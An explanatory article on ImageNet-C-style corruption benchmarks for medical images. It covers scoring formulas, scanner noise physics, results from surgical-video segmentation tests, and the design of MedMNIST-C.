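# ImageNet-C-style corruption benchmarks for medical images

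## What is ImageNet-C, and what is different about medical images?

A corruption benchmark tests how well an image classifier, a program that assigns each image to one of several classes, works on damaged images. A corruption is a fixed operation, such as adding noise or blur, that a script applies to the test images without regard to their labels. The best-known corruption benchmark is ImageNet-C, which dates from 2019 and covers everyday photographs. Since about 2020, researchers have built similar benchmarks for X-rays, CT and MRI scans, microscope slides, skin photographs and other medical images. Hospital images vary in quality, and a model's accuracy on clean images is a poor guide to its accuracy on blurred or badly lit ones.

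### The design of ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, started from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They wrote code for 15 corruptions in four families and applied each one at five severity levels, from 1 (mild) to 5 (severe), which gives 75 corrupted versions of every photograph. They also made one extra corruption per family, which they left out of the test.

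| Family | Test corruptions | Held back for validation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Most of the corruptions imitate effects found in real photographs. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and bit errors can cause impulse noise, which looks like scattered specks of the wrong colour. Where possible, the effect varies between images even at the same severity level, so each image has its own fog cloud, for example. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage.

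The five levels cover a wide range, and the highest can be too severe. *SwordBench* (2026), a study of image representations that uses ImageNet-C, leaves out level 5 because the damage often hides the object. A wrong answer on such an image reveals little about the model. Mu and Gilmer (2019) made this concern an explicit design rule in *MNIST-C*, an early adaptation of the method to small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They tuned the strength of 31 candidate corruptions so that a network's accuracy fell while a person could still read the digit, then kept 15 that were realistic and did not duplicate one another. Label preservation, the condition that the original label must still be correct after the corruption, is harder to check in medicine, where only an expert can read the image.

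Hendrycks and Dietterich also say that developers should not train a model on the 15 test corruptions, and should state it clearly if they do, because the benchmark should measure how a model handles damage that was absent from its training. Developers may use other training data, ordinary alterations such as cropping and mirroring, and other distortions such as uniform noise. They can tune a method on the held-back corruptions instead of the test corruptions.

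Mu and Gilmer's experiments show how much accuracy depends on whether a network has trained on the corruptions it is tested on. Their small network classified 99.2% of clean digits correctly and 91.2% of corrupted ones. Further training on any single corruption brought accuracy on that corruption back to about 99%. When they trained on 30 of the 31 candidate corruptions and tested on the one left out, average accuracy rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%.

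### How the scores work

The basic quantity is the top-1 error, the share of images for which the model's first choice is wrong. Write $E_{s,c}^{f}$ for the error of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and $E_{\text{clean}}^{f}$ for its error on the original images. Corruptions differ in difficulty, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of a baseline, AlexNet, a network from 2012. AlexNet's average error was 92.3% under impulse noise and only 56.5% under brightness changes. The corruption error (CE) for one corruption is

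$$\text{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the plain average of this figure over the 15 corruptions. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by construction.

A model can have a low mCE simply because it makes few errors on clean images. The relative corruption error therefore counts only the errors that the damage adds:

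$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{f} - E_{\text{clean}}^{f}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

Its average over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE. The following invented numbers are the error rates, in percent, of AlexNet and two other models under one corruption.

| Invented example | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Sum of levels 1–5 |
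|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 350 |
| Model A | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 250 |
| Model B | 30 | 34 | 40 | 48 | 58 | 70 | 250 |

Both models have a CE of 250/350, or 71%. Model A's relative score is (250 − 5 × 20)/(350 − 5 × 40) = 150/150, or 100%, and Model B's is (250 − 5 × 30)/150 = 100/150, or 67%. Model A does better than AlexNet only because its clean error is lower. The corruption raises the error of both Model A and AlexNet by an average of 30 percentage points, and Model B's by 20. If the benchmark had one other corruption, and Model A's CE on it were 60%, its mCE would be the average of 71% and 60%, about 66%.

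The 2019 paper omits the brackets in the second formula, so a reader could think the clean error is subtracted from the sum only once. The published results show that it is subtracted from every term. Under Gaussian noise, AlexNet's average error was 88.6%. ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, had a CE of 80%, so its average error was about 71%. Subtracting the clean errors (23.9% for ResNet-50, 43.5% for AlexNet) from these averages gives 47 over 45.1, or 104%, the relative figure in the paper's results. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024), the broadest medical version of the benchmark, includes the brackets.

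Hendrycks and Dietterich's comparison shows why they wanted both scores. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell from 100% to 76.7%, but the relative mCE rose slightly, to 105.0%. They concluded that most of the apparent gain in robustness came from better clean accuracy. Those networks are now old, and both scores have weaknesses, including their dependence on the chosen baseline.

### Average damage and deliberate attack

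ImageNet-C measures average performance under common kinds of damage. In the paper's notation, corruption robustness is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\left(f(c(x)) = y\right)\right]$$

that is, the probability that the model gives the right label $y$ for a corrupted image $c(x)$, averaged over a set of corruptions $C$. In principle the average should reflect how often each corruption occurs in the world. In practice the mCE gives all 15 the same weight.

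Much other research on robustness concerns adversarial attack. An attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ to the image that makes this particular model fail, and the usual measure is the worst case within a size limit $b$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P_{(x,y)\sim D}\left(f(x+\delta) = y\right)$$

An adversarial change depends on the model under attack and may be invisible to a person, while a corruption is the same for every model and is often easy to see. The blur from an out-of-focus microscope doesn't depend on which classifier is used, so the average-case measure is a closer match for ordinary faults in hospital equipment.

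Success on adversarial tests does not guarantee success on corruption tests, or vice versa. Mu and Gilmer tested three networks trained to resist adversarial attack. These networks made 2.1 to 2.4 times as many errors on corrupted digits as the plain network. One averaged 79% accuracy over the whole benchmark but read only 10% of brightened digits correctly, no better than guessing. Mu and Gilmer also note earlier findings that adversarial training improved corruption robustness on small colour photographs, so the relation varies with the data. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) accordingly runs both kinds of test on a compact medical classifier.

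### What medical images are made of

Each kind of medical imaging, or modality, forms its picture in a different way:

- X-ray: a detector records the rays that pass through the body as a single flat image.
- CT (computed tomography): an X-ray source rotates around the patient and software builds cross-sections that map tissue density.
- MRI (magnetic resonance imaging): the scanner measures radio-frequency energy from protons in a strong magnetic field, which shows soft tissue well.
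- Ultrasound: a probe sends sound waves into the body and forms an image from the echoes.
- OCT (optical coherence tomography): light produces high-resolution cross-sections, most often of the retina.
- Fundus photography: a camera photographs the back of the eye.
- Dermatoscopy: a magnifying instrument shows a skin lesion in close-up.
- Slide microscopy: a microscope or slide scanner captures tissue or blood cells on glass.
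- Endoscopy: a small camera films the inside of the body.

The last four usually produce colour pictures that resemble ordinary photographs. Radiology images go through more steps to become computer files. *Quick guide on radiology image pre-processing for deep learning applications* (Masoudi, Harmon and colleagues, 2021) describes the process for CT and MRI. The scanner measures a signal, and software reconstructs an image from it. The image is saved in DICOM format, the clinical standard, with details of the patient and the scanner settings. Radiologists open the file through the hospital's picture archive and adjust the display to suit the organ they want to see.

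Research datasets then add more processing steps. For *MedMNIST v2*, the collection of small medical images from which MedMNIST-C derives, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2023) shrank chest X-rays from 1,024 × 1,024 pixels to 28 × 28, converted CT values to grey, and stored everything at 8 bits per pixel. A later edition, MedMNIST+, offers sizes up to 224 × 224, and MedMNIST-C applies its corruptions to those finished files. Its simulated noise therefore skips the reconstruction, grey-scale conversion and resizing that alter noise from a real scanner.

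### Bit depth and the CT window

An ordinary greyscale picture has 8 bits per pixel, enough for 256 shades. Medical images have 12 to 16 bits, or 4,096 to 65,536 shades, according to *Pixel-Level Deep Segmentation*, a study of muscle on CT. CT values are measured in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale of tissue density on which water is 0 and air is −1000. MRI has no such standard scale, and the same tissue can have different values in two scans of one patient on the same machine.

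To fit CT values into 256 shades, radiologists choose a window, a range of HU defined by its centre $L$ and its width $W$. Everything below the range turns black (0), everything above it turns white (255), and a value $v$ inside it becomes

$$g = 255 \times \frac{v - (L - W/2)}{W}$$

The default windowing formula in DICOM (2024) includes a small shift for whole numbers, so a window with centre 0 and width 100 maps values of −50 or below to 0 and values above 49 to 255.

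Rojas-Pizarro, Vásquez-Venegas and colleagues (2026), in *A CT Dataset with RECIST Measurements and Comprehensive Segmentation Masks*, used a lung window of centre −500 and width 1400 (from −1200 to 200 HU) and an abdomen window of centre 40 and width 350 (from −135 to 215 HU). Two tissues at 68 and 84 HU are about 12 shades apart in the abdomen window and about 3 apart in the lung window. A corruption that brightens an image by 20 shades corresponds to a shift of about 110 HU in the lung window and 27 HU in the abdomen window. The same setting in the code therefore represents quite different physical changes. Changing the contrast later cannot recover values outside the window.

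Some researchers feed several windows to a network at once. *Accurate and Efficient Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection and Subtype Classification* combines brain, subdural and soft-tissue windows of one head slice in the three channels that normally hold red, green and blue. A corruption written for colour photographs would treat these windows as colours and alter the image in odd ways.

It is less clear how much a classifier's performance drops when its images are reduced to 8 bits. In *WindowNet*, Wollek, Hyska and colleagues (2023) trained the same network on chest X-rays at 8 and 12 bits. Its average AUC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.759 at 8 bits and 0.772 at 12. The difference is small, the data come from one institution, and the confidence intervals overlap for each of the 14 findings.

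### Small lesions and unequal classes

The object in an ImageNet photograph often fills much of the frame. In Rojas-Pizarro and colleagues' scans, the median lung tumour was 9.8 mm across, and a pixel in the chest images measured about 0.61 mm. A tumour of that size is roughly 16 pixels wide in a 512 × 512 slice, and shrinking the slice to 224 × 224 reduces it to about 7 pixels. A blur that leaves a dog recognisable could completely remove a tumour that small.

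Diagnostic evidence can also lie in texture rather than outline. *MedFuse*, a study of medical classifiers, describes microscopic texture as the main feature of the colon-tissue and kidney-cell datasets in MedMNIST, and cell shape as the main feature of the blood-cell dataset. Blur and compression degrade fine detail first. If a classifier fails on a blurred tissue slide, the classifier may be fragile or the evidence may no longer be in the image, and the error rate alone is not enough to tell which.

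Medical datasets can also have uneven class sizes because some diseases are rare, whereas ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures in every class. Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking model prototyping through the MedMNIST+ dataset collection*, measured the evenness of each dataset on a scale from 0 (all images are in one class) to 1 (all classes are equal). The training sets scored 0.99 for colon tissue, 0.58 for skin lesions and 0.26 for chest X-rays. Plain error is misleading on uneven data. In a hypothetical set of 90 harmless and 10 malignant lesions, a model that labels every lesion harmless has an error of only 10%, but its balanced error, which is one minus the average of the per-class hit rates, is 50%. Di Salvo and colleagues replaced plain error with balanced error in both ImageNet-C formulas.

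### Why medical researchers took up the method

The more direct test would use images with real flaws, but someone would have to find those images, identify and grade the flaw in each, and obtain labels that experts trust. Masoudi and colleagues say that privacy rules and a shortage of expert labels limit medical data in general. Rojas-Pizarro and colleagues needed two radiologists and nine radiology residents to outline the lesions in just 58 CT scans, even with software that drafted part of the work.

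Real data also mix possible causes of failure together. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026) cites a study by Mårtensson and colleagues in which a model performed much worse on MRI scans from unfamiliar scanners and protocols. This is good evidence of a failure in practice, but when scanner, protocol and patients all change at once, it is hard to tell which caused the drop.

Synthetic corruption avoids most of this. Each corrupted image keeps the label of its clean original and can be compared with it, and any laboratory can repeat the test at the same five severity levels for little more than the cost of computing time. However, the method assumes that simulated damage resembles real damage and that the diagnosis can still be read from the corrupted image.

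Even a simple version of the test gives information that clean accuracy does not. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) applied six corruptions to the colon-tissue images and compared ResNet-50 with the smaller ResNet-18. ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images but not consistently more robust.

Medical imaging researchers adopted corruption benchmarks more slowly than the rest of computer vision. Di Salvo and colleagues found separate efforts for skin, pathology and blood-cell images, each scored differently, from plain accuracy to balanced versions of the relative corruption error. This made results hard to compare across modalities, so they built MedMNIST-C to put 12 datasets under a single set of rules.

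## Which ImageNet-C corruptions make sense in medical images?

The ImageNet-C code runs on any image file, so it can add snow to an endoscopic image. Some medical studies have used the suite almost unchanged, and others have picked a few general corruptions from it.

### The full suite on surgical video

*SAM Meets Robotic Surgery* (Wang, Islam and colleagues, 2023) tested Segment Anything (SAM), a general model for segmentation, which means marking the pixels that belong to an object. SAM learned from more than a billion object outlines, mainly in everyday photographs. A user gives it a prompt, such as a point or a box, to indicate what to outline. The researchers used it to outline surgical instruments in frames from EndoVis18, a public set of robotic surgery videos, and scored it by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true outlines share divided by the total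 area they cover.

The benchmark uses 18 corruptions, including snow, frost and fog, at five severity levels. These are all 19 ImageNet-C corruptions (15 for testing and four for validation) except elastic distortion. Elastic distortion shifts parts of the image, so an instrument would no longer line up with its reference outline.

*SAM 2 in Robotic Surgery* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test on SAM 2, a newer version that can also follow an object through a video. The table shows some of the IoU scores, in percent, for separating instruments from background.

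| Corruption | SAM, level 1 | SAM, level 5 | SAM 2 on images, level 5 | SAM 2 on video, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 89.4 | 89.4 | 90.2 | 65.2 |
| JPEG compression | 58.8 | 56.8 | 65.2 | 39.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 77.7 | 57.1 | 68.1 | 18.5 |
| Motion blur | 83.0 | 66.3 | 71.5 | 46.9 |
| Contrast | 85.8 | 66.6 | 72.9 | 25.4 |
| Snow | 84.1 | 77.7 | 83.0 | 43.4 |
| Frost | 83.1 | 76.8 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
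| Fog | 85.4 | 78.8 | 80.7 | 38.7 |
| Brightness | 87.4 | 86.4 | 88.6 | 64.7 |

JPEG compression and Gaussian noise hurt SAM most, and brightness hurt it least. Compression lowered SAM's score by about 31 points at the mildest level and barely lowered it further at higher levels, so the five JPEG levels tested nearly the same thing. In both image tests, SAM also received a box around each instrument, drawn from the annotations, which gave it the instrument's approximate location however bad the picture was.

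In the video test, SAM 2 received only one point in the first frame. The mildest impulse noise cut its score from 65.2% to 23.6%, but mild spatter raised it to 72.6%. Tracking from a single point seems unstable, so small differences in the video column probably mean little.

SAM 2's score dropped less than SAM's under most corruptions, but the two models were tested on different corrupted images. Yu and colleagues no longer had the earlier set, so they generated a new one. They argue that the overall statistics are consistent. The frost results are still odd, because level 5 frost lowered SAM's score by 12.5 points and SAM 2's by less than one. The new frost may have been weaker.

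In a later version of the first study, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a small SAM model on surgical images to find instruments without a prompt. It scored 71.4% on clean frames, 24.3% under the mildest Gaussian noise and 3.8% under the strongest. Noise lowered scores more than blur did, although the paper names blur as the main weakness. At level 5, the model scored 4–6% under the four noise corruptions and 27–44% under the five blurs. The model was smaller than the original SAM and had no box prompts, so comparing the two cannot show that fine-tuning made it fragile.

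SAM also made mistakes on frames with no added corruption. Wang and colleagues list blood, reflections, shadows and motion blur among the difficult conditions. The generic suite includes motion blur but not blood, reflections or local shadows.

### Smaller generic suites

*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* used a shorter list of corruptions: Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur, a brightness-contrast change, JPEG compression and cutout, which blanks out part of the image. The study applied each at three severity levels to seven MedMNIST datasets, including blood cells, chest X-rays and breast ultrasound. It compared four small networks, each trained from scratch on 50 images per class.

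ZACH-ViT had the best average rank on both clean and corrupted images (1.57 for each). Corruption lowered its F1 score, which combines precision and hit rate and is averaged here over the classes, from 0.597 to 0.559 on blood cells and from 0.304 to 0.255 on retinal OCT scans. The clean OCT score was already poor, which left little room for a large drop. Another network, ABMIL, kept 96% of its clean performance, compared with 92% for ZACH-ViT, but its clean score on blood cells was only 0.232. The study's main scores are averages over all five corruptions, so they don't show whether noise on an ultrasound image mattered more than a blank patch.

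*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* uses corruptions better suited to slide scanners: defocus, motion blur, pixelation, changes in brightness and saturation, and stain, which is specific to pathology. It measures robustness as the probability that a model still gives the right label after a random alteration of a given kind. ResNet-18 classified 90.7% of the clean colon-tissue images correctly, but its robustness score was 40.2% under motion blur, 66.0% under defocus and 77.0% under saturation changes. ResNet-50 scored 40.7%, 72.3% and 76.9% on the same three corruptions.

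Brightness changes barely affected SAM but were a serious problem here. ResNet-18 scored 62.8% when brightness changed in one direction and 76.8% when it changed in the other. The two studies used different tasks, models and corruption strengths, so neither result shows how harmful brightness changes are to medical models in general.

### What each corruption could stand for

A corruption is realistic for a modality if something in the equipment, the patient or the file handling could cause similar damage. The table describes the main ImageNet-C corruptions in physical terms.

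| Corruption | Possible cause in medical images | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Electronic noise in cameras; thermal noise in MRI where the signal is strong | Dark areas of MRI images |
| Shot noise | Too few photons in X-ray, CT or camera images | Ultrasound, MRI |
| Impulse noise | Errors in data transmission | As a routine fault of a working scanner |
| Speckle noise | Interference between waves in ultrasound and OCT | X-ray, CT, ordinary camera images |
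| Defocus blur | A badly focused lens in microscopy, dermatoscopy, endoscopy or eye photography | X-ray, CT, MRI |
| Motion blur | Movement of the patient, slide or camera | MRI, where movement has other effects |
| Brightness and contrast | Lighting, exposure or display settings | As a change in the tissue itself |
| JPEG compression | Lossy storage or transfer | Files that stay uncompressed |
| Pixelation | Enlarging a low-resolution image | Full-resolution clinical files |
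| Snow, frost, fog | At most, haze in front of an endoscope | Almost everywhere |
| Elastic distortion | Soft tissue or a tissue section changing shape | Bone and other rigid structures |

### Noise in X-ray images

The noise corruptions differ in how the noise depends on the brightness of the image. Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has the same spread everywhere. For the other two, Heine, Fowler and Schabath (2024), in *Fourier analysis of signal dependent noise images*, give models that reduce, in their simplest form, to

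$$\text{shot: } I_c = I + \sqrt{I}\,u \qquad\qquad \text{speckle: } I_c = I \times v$$

where $I$ is the clean brightness, $u$ is random noise centred on zero and $v$ is a random factor with a positive average. If one area is four times as bright as another, its shot noise is twice as strong and its speckle four times as strong.

Shot noise makes sense as a corruption for X-ray images. *Toward a priori noise characterization for real-time edge-aware denoising in fluoroscopic devices*, a study of live X-ray video, models the photon count at each pixel as a Poisson process, in which the variance equals the expected count. Cutting the dose to a tenth therefore makes the noise about 3.2 (√10) times as strong relative to the signal. This applies to pixel values that are proportional to the photon count, but processing for display can make them no longer proportional.

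Speckle noise is harder to justify in X-ray images. Di Salvo and colleagues describe these images as particularly prone to Gaussian, speckle, impulse and shot noise, and MedMNIST-C applies all four to its chest X-ray and CT datasets. According to Heine and colleagues, speckle arises in coherent systems such as ultrasound, where waves reinforce or cancel one another depending on their phase. Standard mammography, a form of X-ray imaging, is not coherent, and its characteristic noise is shot noise.

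X-ray detectors have some noise that grows in proportion to the signal. *A GPU Simulation Tool for Training and Optimisation* fitted a Poisson term and a multiplicative term to the noise of three detectors, and found that the constant, additive term was less than 1% of the total. A multiplicative corruption could therefore imitate part of the noise in an X-ray, although speckle is not the cause of that noise.

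It may also have the wrong pattern. Maruyama and Saitou (2026), in *Quantitative evaluation of a deep learning‐based noise reduction algorithm in digital radiography*, list three main sources of X-ray noise: photon statistics, the readout electronics, and structural noise from uneven detectors or fixed patterns. Structural noise can form visible shapes. *Evaluation of cassette‐based digital radiography detectors using standardized image quality metrics* shows that a badly calibrated detector can leave blocks or the outlines of exposure sensors in the image, and that a system with a fixed grid can leave grid lines. A speckle script would miss these shapes because it draws new random values for each image.

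Gaussian noise is a better approximation. *Model‐based image restoration targeting higher‐dose digital mammography* notes that at normal clinical doses the Poisson part of the noise looks nearly Gaussian. But its variance still depends on the signal, and the noise in neighbouring pixels is correlated, whereas ImageNet-C adds noise of equal strength to every pixel independently.

Software in the X-ray system also changes the noise. Maruyama and Saitou compared two noise reduction programs on a commercial system. The deep learning program removed much more noise than the conventional one at low doses, but its advantage shrank at the standard dose. In at least some settings, both programs treated fine noise differently from coarse noise. A classifier in a hospital would receive images with this processed noise, which may look quite different from the unprocessed noise that a script adds.

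None of these X-ray sources treats impulse noise as a main component. *Performance and Robustness of Regional Image Segmentation*, a study of knee cartilage on MRI, links it mostly to data transmission and describes it as pixels that turn fully black or white. It could affect a digital file from any modality, so it is a reasonable way to test robustness to transmission faults, though it does not imitate a low-dose scan well.

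### Noise in MRI

MRI noise starts out Gaussian and usually does not stay that way. As *MRI at low field* explains, the scanner records complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and thermal noise adds Gaussian errors to both. The Fourier transform that turns the data into an image preserves this. Doctors, however, usually look at the magnitude of each complex number:

$$M = \sqrt{(A + n_1)^2 + n_2^2}$$

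Here $A$ is the true signal, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the two Gaussian errors, each with standard deviation $\sigma$. The result follows a Rician distribution. *Nonlocal Means-Based Denoising for Medical Images* gives its density as

$$p(m \mid A, \sigma) = \frac{m}{\sigma^2} \exp\left(-\frac{m^2 + A^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) I_0\left(\frac{Am}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

for $m \geq 0$, where $I_0$ is a standard function (the modified Bessel function of order zero).

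This distribution is close to a Gaussian when the signal is much stronger than the noise. It becomes lopsided below a signal-to-noise ratio of about 2, and becomes a Rayleigh distribution where there is no signal. Suppose $\sigma$ is 10 shades of grey. In tissue with a true value of 200, both kinds of noise give values centred on about 200 with a spread of about 10. In the black background, real magnitude noise averages 12.5 shades, but a Gaussian corruption averages only 4 because the file stores negative values as zero. The corruption therefore leaves the background too dark, and it can mislead in dim tissue or low-quality scans for the same reason.

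Even the Rician model does not cover every scanner. According to *Spherical Deconvolution of Multichannel Diffusion MRI Data with Non-Gaussian Noise Models*, modern machines usually have 4 to 32 receiver coils, and the noise distribution depends on how the software combines their signals. An MRI benchmark should ideally add noise to the complex data. If only finished images are available, the magnitude formula still matches a single-coil scan more closely than Gaussian noise does.

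### Blur, brightness and file damage

Defocus blur needs a lens or something that acts like one, so it makes sense for microscopes, endoscopes and cameras. Di Salvo and colleagues also found it among the known faults of OCT. X-ray, CT and MRI scanners do not focus an image through a camera lens, but a soft, general blur can still represent a loss of sharpness on X-ray or CT.

Motion can be a problem in every modality, but ImageNet-C's motion blur does not suit them all. It smears a photograph as if the camera had moved during the exposure, which is a fair imitation of a shaking endoscope or a slide moving under the microscope. An MRI scanner builds its image from frequency data collected over time, so patient movement can cause repeated ghost images instead of a simple smear. Zoom blur suits fewer cases, mainly those where a camera moves quickly towards the body.

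Hendrycks and Dietterich connect brightness to daylight, and contrast to lighting and the object's colour. In endoscopy and microscopy, brightness depends on the lamp and the exposure instead. A brighter CT image more plausibly reflects a different window setting than a denser organ. A fixed brightness change therefore tests display or conversion settings, and should be described that way in the benchmark.

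JPEG compression and pixelation come from how an image file was stored and processed. Hendrycks and Dietterich attribute pixelation to enlarging a low-resolution image, which can easily happen when researchers resize medical images. Both corruptions can apply to any modality, but how often they occur depends on the archive and the software. The large performance losses under JPEG compression in the SAM study matter most for a hospital that compresses its surgical video heavily, and much less for one that sends the camera signal straight to the model.

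### Weather and elastic distortion

ImageNet-C's frost and snow corruptions, which imitate ice crystals on a lens or window and falling snow, have no sensible medical counterparts. Fog is slightly more defensible for endoscopy, because smoke or condensation can create a haze in front of the camera, but the script draws a random cloud with a general graphics algorithm, not one fitted to surgical smoke. Spatter, meant as rain or mud, could represent drops of fluid on an endoscope lens if the colour and shape were right.

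Elastic distortion stretches and squeezes small areas of the image. Soft organs change shape, and so can a thin slice of tissue on a slide. But the distortion could also change the evidence for the diagnosis, such as the outline of a blood cell. In a segmentation test, researchers could apply the same distortion to the reference outline, which would solve the alignment problem that led Wang and colleagues to drop elastic distortion. Researchers would still need to check that the resulting anatomy is possible.

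### How researchers choose corruptions

Benchmark designers often start with published reports of faults in each modality, as Di Salvo and colleagues did. This is quick and covers many kinds of image, but it can repeat loose terminology from those reports, as with X-ray speckle. Checking each proposed corruption against the physics of the scanner catches such errors but doesn't show how common a fault is in hospitals.

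Another approach is to select corruptions by their effect on models. Mu and Gilmer cut their 31 candidates to 15 after training a network on various combinations of them to learn which ones caused similar failures. They interpreted realism broadly, and included replacing a digit with the output of an edge detector because they thought this resembled a physical alteration.

The choice of test models matters a great deal under this rule. Mu and Gilmer's plain network classified 97.3% of brightened digits correctly, so a designer who dropped every corruption that an ordinary model could handle would have dropped brightness. The benchmark would then have missed the collapse in accuracy of one of their adversarially trained networks on the same digits.

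A suite can also be judged by how well it predicts errors on other images. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) applied nine corruptions to pathology images. It found that errors on the ordinary validation images correlated weakly with errors on the test set, and that using the corrupted validation images raised the correlation. Clinicians can also judge whether an image looks like one they might receive at work, which none of these methods can assess.

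### The case for an unchanged suite

There are good reasons to keep the list unchanged. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a standard dataset partly to stop researchers from changing the criteria or reporting only favourable results. A team that selects its own corruptions can, even by accident, choose ones its model handles well. A general suite also tests how a model responds to damage that its designers did not expect. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that people cope easily with new photo filters, and want models to cope with new corruptions too.

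These arguments support having a fixed list more than they support using this particular one. A group could publish a list for ultrasound or pathology before testing any model, and everyone could then use it. General computer vision already uses more than one list. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) includes ImageNet-3DCC and CCC. ImageNet-3DCC has camera faults such as low-light noise, near and far focus errors and video compression, while CCC applies the familiar corruptions in random pairs.

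The medical studies that borrowed the generic method are also hard to compare with one another. The surgical tests used 18 corruptions at five severity levels, while ZACH-ViT used five corruptions at three levels, and the studies measured different tasks with different scores.

Irrelevant corruptions may do little harm when the aim is only to rank two models. The average of all 18 level 5 scores on surgical images is 70.4% for SAM and 77.6% for SAM 2. Without snow, frost and fog, the averages are 69.0% and 76.2%, so the gap stays at about 7.2 points. But for a hospital that wants to know how a model will behave with a dirty lens or a low-dose scan, a short suite with a known cause for each corruption is more useful. The generic suite can serve as an extra test, with its scores listed separately.

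## How was MedMNIST-C built, and what did it find?

MedMNIST-C gives each kind of medical image its own list of corruptions. Di Salvo and colleagues started from 12 public datasets, searched the literature for faults that affect each kind of image, and wrote code to imitate those faults at five severity levels. They presented the work in October 2024 at a workshop of MICCAI, a large conference on medical imaging.

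### The source images

The images in MedMNIST-C come from the 12 two-dimensional datasets of MedMNIST+, each with fixed training, validation and test sets. The datasets cover nine modalities: chest X-ray, abdominal CT, dermatoscopy, fundus photography, OCT, breast ultrasound, and microscopy of colon tissue, blood cells and kidney cells. They include no MRI or endoscopy images. The breast ultrasound dataset has 546 training images and 156 test images, while the kidney-cell dataset has 165,466 training images.

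Yang, Shi and colleagues explain in *MedMNIST*, the collection's code repository, that they put all the files into one format so that users need no background knowledge. They say the collection is not for clinical use.

Di Salvo and colleagues used the largest available size, 224 × 224 pixels, which suits many standard classifiers but is small for a medical image. Shrinking a 1,024 × 1,024 chest X-ray to that size removes about 95% of its pixels.

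Shrinking an image also reduces its noise. If the software averages 21 neighbouring pixels into one, and the noise in each is independent, the noise becomes about 4.6 times weaker (√21). Noise with a spread of 10 shades in the small picture would then correspond to a spread of about 46 shades in the full X-ray. The true factor is probably smaller, because real X-ray noise is partly correlated between neighbouring pixels, but noise that looks mild at 224 × 224 may still represent a very poor scan.

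### The corruptions for each dataset

The benchmark has five categories of corruption: digital, noise, blur, colour and task-specific. The two digital corruptions, JPEG compression and pixelation, apply to every dataset, so the table counts them in the totals but doesn't list them. A plus-minus sign marks an increase and a decrease, counted as two corruptions, and a minus sign marks a decrease only.

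| Datasets | Noise | Blur | Colour | Task-specific | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (colon tissue), BloodMNIST (blood cells) | None | Defocus, motion | Brightness ±, contrast ±, saturation | Stain deposit, bubble | 11 each |
| ChestMNIST and PneumoniaMNIST (X-ray), OrganAMNIST, OrganCMNIST and OrganSMNIST (CT) | Gaussian, speckle, impulse, shot | Gaussian | Brightness ±, contrast ± | Gamma ± | 13 each |
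| DermaMNIST (skin lesions) | Gaussian, speckle, impulse, shot | Defocus, motion, zoom | Brightness ±, contrast ± | Black corner, characters | 15 |
| RetinaMNIST (fundus photographs) | Gaussian, speckle | Defocus, motion | Brightness −, contrast − | None | 8 |
| TissueMNIST (kidney cells) | Impulse | Gaussian | Brightness ±, contrast ± | None | 8 |
| OCTMNIST (retinal OCT) | Speckle | Defocus, motion | Contrast − | None | 6 |
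| BreastMNIST (ultrasound) | Speckle | Motion | Brightness ±, contrast − | None | 7 |

The totals add up to 131, which at five severity levels each makes 655 corrupted test sets. OrganAMNIST's 17,778 test images alone yield more than 1.1 million corrupted ones. Di Salvo and colleagues released 183.6 GB of files. They left out the kidney cell images for lack of space, but users can generate those with the published software.

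For the colon and blood slides, the task-specific corruptions imitate stain deposits and air bubbles. Defocus and motion blur represent problems during image capture, and the colour changes represent differences in lighting and scanners. These two datasets have no noise corruptions, and the paper doesn't explain why.

The X-ray and CT datasets share one list, although the two modalities form their images differently. Their task-specific corruption is a change in gamma, which alters the middle greys and leaves pure black and pure white as they are. In its usual form, a grey value $v$ from 0 to 255 becomes

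$$255 \times \left(\frac{v}{255}\right)^{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, a dark grey of 64 becomes a middle grey of 128. Di Salvo and colleagues include gamma correction because it is often used to adjust the luminance of both kinds of image. It therefore represents a processing choice more than a scanner fault.

Skin images have the longest list of corruptions, partly because Di Salvo and colleagues could draw on an earlier corruption benchmark for skin cancer. The list includes black corners, which come from the round view of a dermatoscope, and characters, which imitate text that a camera prints over the picture.

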